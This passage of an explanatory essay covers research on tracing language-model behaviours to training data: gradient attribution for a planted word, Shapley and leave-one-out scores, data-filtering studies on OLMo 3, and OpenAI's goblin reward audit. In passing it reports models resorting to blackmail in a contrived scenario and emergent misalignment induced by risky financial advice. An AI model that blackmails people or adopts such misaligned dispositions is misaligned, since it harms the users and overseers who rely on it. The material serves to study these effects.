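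GRPO's treatment of rewards explains why. If all four responses in a group earn the same reward, the group produces no update. If one earns more than the other three, which are tied, GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation, so that response gets a weight of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, whether it earned 8 more or only 1 more. A step's gradient is therefore large mainly when rewards differ within many of its groups, and the bonus created such differences. The methods had identified the steps in which the model learned something, and much of what it learned in this experiment came from the bonus.

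When Nautiyal looked only at early steps that had produced an update, every method was within about 0.03 of chance. This was almost inevitable, because rollouts in the same step shared a score and most of these steps mixed rollouts with and without the bonus.

#### Ranking single rollouts

Computing a separate gradient for each rollout should solve that problem. The training logs did not contain the text of the responses, so Nautiyal generated new responses from the model after 100 steps. The test was whether a method ranked a response with "QZXBT" above one without it in the same group. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

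By then, between 82% and 93% of responses contained "QZXBT", so a response without it was unusual for the model. Simply ranking responses by how probable the model found them did as well as any gradient method or better. Nautiyal then adjusted the scores statistically for this probability and repeated the main measurement with new responses from two of the models:

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
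| Direction of the gradient | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Direction, new responses | 0.446 | 0.526 | – |
| Size of the gradient | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Only the direction of a gradient carries information about what the model would learn from a response. On seed 0, size worked but direction did not. Seed 1 gave the opposite result, but with new responses from the same model, direction was no longer distinguishable from chance. A researcher with one seed and one set of responses could therefore have reached either conclusion. None of the three seeds met the standard Nautiyal had set in advance, which required direction to do clearly better than both chance and size.

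This is a single preprint by an independent researcher, about one small model, one algorithm and one planted word. The problem with gradient size depends on how GRPO scales rewards, so it may not affect PPO in the same way. The test of single rollouts used one attribution method on new responses that the model had never trained on, so it measured whether the method could recognise the habit, not whether it could find the rollouts that had taught it. The results show that a score well above chance is weak evidence until someone has compared it with the size of the gradient and the probability of the response, over several seeds and sets of responses. They don't show that attribution is impossible in reinforcement learning.

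Nautiyal found a more stable signal in the gradient of the word "QZXBT". On all three seeds, this gradient had a positive cosine similarity with a target built from places where the model had written the word. The values were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no direction in common. A target built by placing the word at the start of an artificial reply gave values near zero or below. Scoring short passages may work better than scoring entire rollouts, because the few fragments that matter in a whole response are outnumbered by the rest. A planted nonsense word is the easiest case because anyone can see where it occurs, whereas a preference such as flattering the user may be spread across a whole response, with no single passage to score.

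## What data experiments cannot show

When two parts of a dataset would each produce a preference alone, removing only one leaves the preference unchanged, and an experimenter who tests each part this way may conclude that neither mattered. The recordings of the drivers Anna and Ben were a mild case, because removing either driver's recordings still lowered the rate of left turns a little.

### Redundant causes

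Suppose an experimenter divides an agent's training data into subsets X and Y, and records 1 if the trained agent prefers left and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives two invented sets of results, with two scores calculated from each:

| Trained on | Either subset suffices | Both subsets needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| X only | 1 | 0 |
| Y only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Leave-one-out score of each subset** | 0 | 1 |
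| **Shapley value of each subset** | ½ | ½ |

A subset's leave-one-out score is how much a preference weakens when the experimenter trains the agent without that subset. If either of two subsets is enough on its own to make an agent prefer left, both scores are zero, even though an agent trained on neither would not prefer left.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the change a subset makes when it is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the subsets one at a time. Whichever of X and Y is added first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages one half. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) lists four requirements and says only the Shapley value meets all of them. Two of these also give one half each, because they require interchangeable subsets to get the same score and all the scores to add up to the total effect, which is 1 here.

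The Shapley value is also one half when the preference needs both subsets, and then a developer who wanted to remove the preference could do so by deleting either one. In the redundant case the developer would have to delete both. A quantity called the interaction index separates the two cases. For two subsets, it is

result with both − result with X only − result with Y only + result with neither

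The index is −1 when the two subsets are redundant and +1 when both are needed. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a negative index means that a group has less influence than the sum of its members' separate influences. Calculating the index requires all four training conditions. Ten subsets would require 1,024 conditions, or 10,240 training runs at ten seeds each.

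Real datasets often contain far more than two examples that teach the same thing. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance*, analyse a model in which examples fall into groups and any one example teaches everything its group can teach. If every group has at least two members, every leave-one-out score is exactly zero. An example's Shapley value is its group's value divided by the number of members, so each example in a group of 1,000 worth 1 in total scores 0.001. A low score can therefore mean that an example teaches very little or that many others teach the same thing.

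*Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects that this way of dividing credit is unfair, since anyone who duplicates a dataset takes half its value without adding any information. The objection matters most when people are paid for their data. It also matters for causal questions, because it shows that these scores describe an example's role within one dataset, and adding or deleting other examples can change the scores.

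### Necessary and sufficient causes

A subset of the training data is necessary for a preference, given the rest of the data, if training without it would not produce the preference. A subset is sufficient, given some background data, if adding it to that data produces the preference. Removal experiments test for necessity, and addition experiments test for sufficiency. When either of two subsets is enough to produce the preference, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. When both are needed, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

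Some causes are neither sufficient nor necessary. If any two of three subsets X, Y and Z produce the preference, no single subset is either. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, describes the status of such factors as one of the key challenges in finding the causes of complex events. One answer, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) recounts, is to count a factor as a cause if it is a necessary member of a sufficient set. X and Y are sufficient together but not alone, so X is a cause, even though removing it from the full dataset has no effect because Y and Z still produce the preference.

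Philosophers also distinguish overdetermination, where two sufficient causes both operate, from preemption, where one operates and prevents the other from operating. The standard puzzle is a man who is both stabbed and poisoned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led David Lewis to revise his theory, which explained causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause.

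One stage of training can preempt another. In Brown and Young's model of the maze agents, training on black crosses raises the value of black, but a second stage on the same mazes adds nothing because the goal has already reached its target value. If the experimenter deletes the first stage, the second raises the value instead. Removing either stage alone therefore shows no effect, although only the first changed the weights. Dyrkolbotn argues that we should regard a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence that it was. A checkpoint saved between the two stages would provide that evidence. If the developer had shuffled the examples from both stages together, no checkpoint could separate their effects.

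An experimenter who suspects that two subsets are redundant can test this by removing both, but first has to guess which subsets belong together. Twenty subsets form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Attribution methods could help by ranking all the examples that seem to have the same effect, so that the experimenter can delete them together.

### The OLMo 3 filtering study

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried this on part of a real fine-tuning dataset. They started from OLMo 3, an open language model with 7 billion weights, as it was after mid-training. This stage came between pretraining and fine-tuning and concentrated on mathematics, code, instructions and written reasoning. They then added LoRA weights and trained them on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the official fine-tuning data.

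They chose seven behaviours that were more common after this fine-tuning:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

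For each behaviour, a language model scored answers to 100 questions.

Rosser and Lee used four kinds of method to rank the training documents by their apparent responsibility for each behaviour. The first was EKFAC, an approximation of the influence function. The second compared how fine-tuning had shifted the model's internal activity on a document with how it had shifted that activity on questions that brought out the behaviour. The third was a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in internal activity. The fourth was a language-model judge that read every document. The researchers removed the top 10% of documents, retrained from the same starting point, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random. They repeated this with 25%.

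Removing the highest-ranked documents reduced most behaviours no more than removing random documents did, whichever method had produced the ranking. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the documents did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. In another test, the researchers kept removing documents that the judge had linked to presenting both sides. The model then presented both sides less often, but random removal produced the same decline, so the smaller quantity of data could explain it.

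Rosser and Lee also deleted the marks that produce bold type from the training examples, but the share of answers with bold type did not fall. This is a surprising result about an unusually visible feature, and it is worth replicating independently.

They also trained the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Neither kind of data has much to do with comforting people or discussing politics, but almost all of the behaviours still appeared. Bold type and comments about valid feelings were less prominent than after full fine-tuning.

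Refusal was the exception. Removing the documents that the probe or the judge had ranked highest reduced it, and training on the narrow datasets did not increase it. When Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of these documents to the coding data, refusal returned and was more common than in the model trained on everything except the top 10%. The removal and the addition together are good evidence that these documents caused refusal. Adding the same number of other documents instead would show how much of the return depended on these in particular.

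#### A test with a known cause

If filtering fails, the ranking method may be poor, or there may be no small set of responsible documents to find. Rosser and Lee tested the methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. The financial advice produced emergent misalignment, as insecure code had done in GPT-4o. Each method removed 6,000 documents:

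| How documents were chosen for removal | Financial advice left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Influence function (EKFAC) | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Shift in internal activity | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |
| Known labels | 0 | 0% |

Filtering worked very well here, so the judge and the probe can find responsible documents when such documents exist. This rules out the simplest explanation for the earlier failures, that the methods never work, but they may still work only when the cause is obvious. Half of the documents in the mixture gave risky financial advice, and nothing else in it resembled them. A faint tendency among thousands of ordinary answers would be harder for a judge to detect.

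Random removal is the right baseline. It halved the amount of financial advice but left the proportion almost unchanged, and misalignment fell by 4.8 percentage points. The influence function lowered misalignment by only 1.8 points more, although it removed 1,230 more of the harmful documents. It also left fewer harmful documents than the method based on internal activity, yet about twice as much misalignment remained. Either some of the documents mattered much more than others, or the retrained models differed by chance.

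### Elicitation or diffuse teaching

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the behaviours that filtering could not remove. One is diffuse teaching, in which every document contributes a little to the behaviour, so no small set is responsible. The other is elicitation. The mid-trained model may already have learned to imitate an assistant that uses bold type, presents both sides and leans liberal. Any fine-tuning data that make it act more like an assistant, even data about code, would then bring out all three behaviours.

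They favour elicitation for most of the behaviours, and some direct evidence supports it. OLMo 3's mid-training data already included Tulu-3, a collection from which its developers drew part of the later fine-tuning data. When the researchers started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay", a common opening, all of the behaviours except refusal moved towards the level of the fine-tuned model, and some reached it. A clear gap remained for refusal, bold type and comments about valid feelings, the same three behaviours that were weaker or absent after training on code.

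The coding-only experiment does not separate the explanations as well as it seems to. According to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the responses in OLMo's fine-tuning data. Their answers to coding problems may show some of the same habits as their answers about politics or feelings, so a model trained only on the coding answers could still learn those habits.

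To distinguish the explanations, researchers can keep the prompts and have a different model write the responses. If the behaviour comes from a disposition that any assistant data would bring out, changing the writer should make little difference. Google DeepMind took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned it on 10,000 of OLMo's prompts, with responses either from OLMo's own data or from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The researchers measured three traits: refusing to believe that the year was 2026, expressing distress when told repeatedly that an answer was wrong, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario.

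Blackmail and confusion about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when the other models had. This is evidence that the responses taught these traits. Distress hardly depended on which model had written the responses, but it fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual prompts with OLMo's.

Elicitation could explain the results if Gemini's responses brought out a Gemini-like character that the model had learned in pretraining, while the other responses brought out a different one. Google DeepMind considers a single such character unlikely because the three traits changed differently. The experiment is also evidence against subliminal learning, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not start from the same weights.

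Starting from an earlier checkpoint is another test, because a model without mid-training should have less to elicit. Rosser and Lee repeated the filtering experiment on such a model for two behaviours, with four times as much training. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially on comments about valid feelings at 10%. This is consistent with elicitation, but the longer training might also have contributed, and the effect was still weaker than they expected.

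On this evidence, elicitation is the better explanation for traits such as presenting both sides, which appeared after training on almost anything. The case for elicitation is weaker for comments about valid feelings, which Rosser and Lee classify as taught during fine-tuning. Yet filtering did not remove these comments from the mid-trained model. So even when fine-tuning teaches a behaviour, researchers may not be able to find the documents that taught it.

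Rosser and Lee's reduced setup may also have favoured elicitation, because a small sample and a limited number of added weights leave less scope for teaching the model something new. The official fine-tuning used about a hundred times as many examples. The smaller version gave usable assistant-like answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model and 14.5% for the model before fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee trained every arm in the same reduced way, so their comparisons are fair for the model they studied, but they don't show how much filtering would achieve at full scale.

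Even if fine-tuning merely elicits a behaviour, training data may still have caused it. The main cause then lies in pretraining or mid-training, where filtering can work. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* removed text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data. The models still did noticeably worse on a test of that knowledge after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. Facts about biology may be easier to keep out than a habit of presenting both sides, because fewer documents contain them. But the result shows that failing to remove something in fine-tuning is only weak evidence that earlier filtering could not have prevented it.

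### Compound changes

Deleting documents changes several properties of a dataset at once. If a developer removes every conversation in which the assistant comforts someone, the dataset also becomes smaller and has fewer personal topics, less informal language and a larger share of code. Any of these differences could cause any later change in the agent's preferences.

For example, Rosser and Lee removed the documents that the probe had linked to ethical frameworks, and the retrained model mentioned such frameworks less. But it also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours, apparently because the removal had prevented it from becoming much of an assistant at all. An experimenter who measured only the target behaviour would have reported a successful and specific intervention.

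Random removal controls for quantity but not for topic or style. A further control is to vary the suspected features separately. Say a warehouse robot learns by copying how often an operator goes left in 1,000 recordings. In the 800 daytime recordings, the operator goes left half the time. In the 200 made at night, the operator always goes left. The robot goes left 60% of the time, and deleting the night recordings lowers this to 50%. To find out whether darkness or the operator's choices made the difference, an experimenter could replace the night recordings in two ways:

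| 200 replacement recordings | Robot goes left |
|---|---|
| Made at night, left half the time | 50% |
| Made by day, always left | 60% |

The whole effect comes from the operator's choices and none of it from darkness. An experiment can show this because light and direction can vary independently. With a language model, it may be impossible to change one feature alone. For instance, removing the warmth from a reply that validates someone's feelings would make it a different kind of reply.

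Swapping responses keeps the prompts fixed, so it avoids some of these problems, but it introduces another. Google DeepMind selected the 734 prompts out of 10,000 for which either Gemini's response or OLMo's mentioned a date. The results for confusion about the year were:

| Date prompts | All other prompts | Confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | OLMo's responses | Present |
| OLMo's responses | Gemini's responses | Absent |
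| Removed | Gemini's responses | Almost unchanged |

The researchers describe this set of prompts as both sufficient and necessary for the confusion. Sufficiency is well supported, since Gemini's responses to these prompts produced the trait even when all the other responses came from OLMo's data. Necessity depends on the comparison. Replacing Gemini's responses to the date prompts with OLMo's prevented the trait, but leaving those prompts out entirely did not. The same pattern appeared for blackmail, with 540 role-playing prompts.

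If OLMo's replacement responses treat a document dated 2026 as unremarkable, training on them teaches the model to accept the date. The swap therefore removes one cause and adds another with the opposite effect, as Luo and colleagues did when they rewrote influential responses.

Compound changes matter less for practical questions. A developer deciding whether to delete a set of documents can learn the effect directly from an experiment that deletes them. The other changes become rival explanations only when the developer attributes the result to one property, such as the documents' politeness. Several different interventions can then narrow the possibilities. If deleting, rewriting and adding polite documents all move a preference in the expected directions, any rival explanation has to account for all three results.

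### OpenAI's goblins

Developers often have to explain a behaviour in a model that would cost too much to retrain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

The investigators found that the mentions were concentrated in one place. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which worked by adding instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

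(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

This does not show that training was responsible. The Nerdy instructions themselves asked for playful language, and people who chose the personality may have asked about games and fantasy more often, which would be a confounder.

OpenAI then audited the reward it had used to train the Nerdy personality by comparing responses to the same task that did and did not contain "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward gave higher scores to the responses with these words. Comparing responses to the same task rules out differences between tasks. But a response that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and that playfulness may have raised its score. The investigators could check this without further training by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same responses and scoring them again.

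The Nerdy reward applied only to Nerdy training, so it did not obviously explain mentions of goblins elsewhere. OpenAI found that these mentions rose during training by nearly the same relative amount with and without the Nerdy instructions, and it infers that the habit spread from the Nerdy setting to the other. It also proposes a loop in which the reward favoured responses with creatures, such responses appeared more often in rollouts, and later fine-tuning data included some of those rollouts. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins.

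| Step in the explanation | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy responses mentioned goblins far more often | Counts from ChatGPT | Shown |
| The Nerdy reward scored responses with creature words higher | Comparisons within the same task | Shown for most datasets |
| The creature words themselves earned the higher scores | The same comparisons | Inferred |
| The reward made goblins more common in Nerdy responses | Mentions rose during training | Inferred |
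| The habit spread to other responses | Parallel rise without the instructions | Inferred |
| Reused responses passed it on to GPT-5.5 | Creature words in the fine-tuning data | Inferred |

The published account includes no run that repeats the training without the suspected reward, so the parallel rise could have had another cause, such as a second reward that favoured colourful metaphors in every setting. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking then fell. That intervention changed the instructions given to a finished model but not the training data. In training, OpenAI both removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. If a later model mentions fewer goblins, it will be unclear whether one of these changes, both, or some other difference between the models was responsible.

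Still, the explanation is a good one. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded responses more likely, so we would expect the fourth step in the table if the reward was large enough. The explanation also accounts for why the problem was so concentrated. The Nerdy instructions alone can't explain the habit, because GPT-5.5 had it despite never launching with the Nerdy personality. Doctors accepted that smoking causes lung cancer without assigning people to smoke, because many kinds of evidence agreed and the alternatives fitted badly. Fewer kinds of evidence support the goblin explanation, but it can be tested directly. OpenAI could resume training from a checkpoint before the rise, with and without the Nerdy reward, and compare several seeds of each.

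### When findings carry over

A well-run experiment shows what a change to the data did to one kind of model. Whether the same change would affect another model depends partly on what that model has already learned. Google DeepMind fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3 Flash and OLMo on the same OLMo data, and the Gemini version expressed significantly more distress. Itzhak and colleagues swapped datasets between models and likewise found that the starting model influenced biases more than the fine-tuning data did.

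Redundancy can also differ between models. Bai and Zhi stress that their groups of interchangeable examples depend on how the learner represents them. Two recordings may be interchangeable for one network but not for another that also represents the background. Deleting one recording would then have no effect on the first network and a large effect on the second, so even an exact leave-one-out score applies only to a particular combination of dataset and learner.

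Refusal shows how hard it is to generalise from a few studies. Filtering the training data reduced it in Rosser and Lee's version of OLMo 3, but deletion did little in Luo and colleagues' experiment with OLMo2-7B. Deleting the examples that supposedly helped refusal most lowered that model's safety score on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, from 0.841 to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the responses in the influential examples to encourage compliance lowered the score to 0.416, and doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.631. The two studies may not conflict, because Luo and colleagues deleted only 2.5% of the data and chose it with influence functions, while Rosser and Lee deleted at least 10% and had most success with probes and judges. Finding out which difference mattered would require applying both procedures to the same model.

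The training stage that matters most may also differ between developers. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) reports that versions of Gemini with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning closely resembled the released models on a range of safety tests. Experiments on Gemini's fine-tuning data may therefore reveal a lot about the released model's behaviour, even if they leave out reinforcement learning. The researchers do not extend their finding to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. Because both versions shared the same pretraining, the comparison also doesn't show how much of the resemblance came from fine-tuning.

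Results from small models may also fail to hold for larger ones. Most experiments that retrain a model many times use a small one, and a larger model may pick up a pattern that a smaller one misses, or have more existing dispositions to elicit. Experimenters can use a small model to find the one or two comparisons that matter, then test those with a few runs of the larger model. Agreement across quite different models is also informative. Removing suspicious fine-tuning examples had weak or unreliable effects in Gemini, in OLMo 3 and in the four models that Luo and colleagues studied, so this result is unlikely to be peculiar to one laboratory's data.

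Results from planted behaviours may also not carry over to natural ones, because planted causes are easier to find. The risky financial advice came from one source, made up half of its training mixture and produced behaviour that was absent without it. BehaviorTrace's nonsense word was similarly easy to recognise. A natural preference may have thousands of weak and redundant sources, some in pretraining. A method that identifies a planted cause perfectly could therefore miss most of what shaped a natural preference.

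Planted behaviours are still useful because they are the only ones whose cause the experimenter knows in advance. Without the financial-advice test, Rosser and Lee could not have told whether their ranking was useless or there were no concentrated causes to find. Researchers could make such tests more realistic by planting a behaviour in 0.2% of the documents instead of half, by giving it two independent sources that each suffice, or by choosing a behaviour that the starting model already shows occasionally. With two sources, removing either one leaves the behaviour in place, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero, and an attribution method that found both would pass a test that leave-one-out fails.
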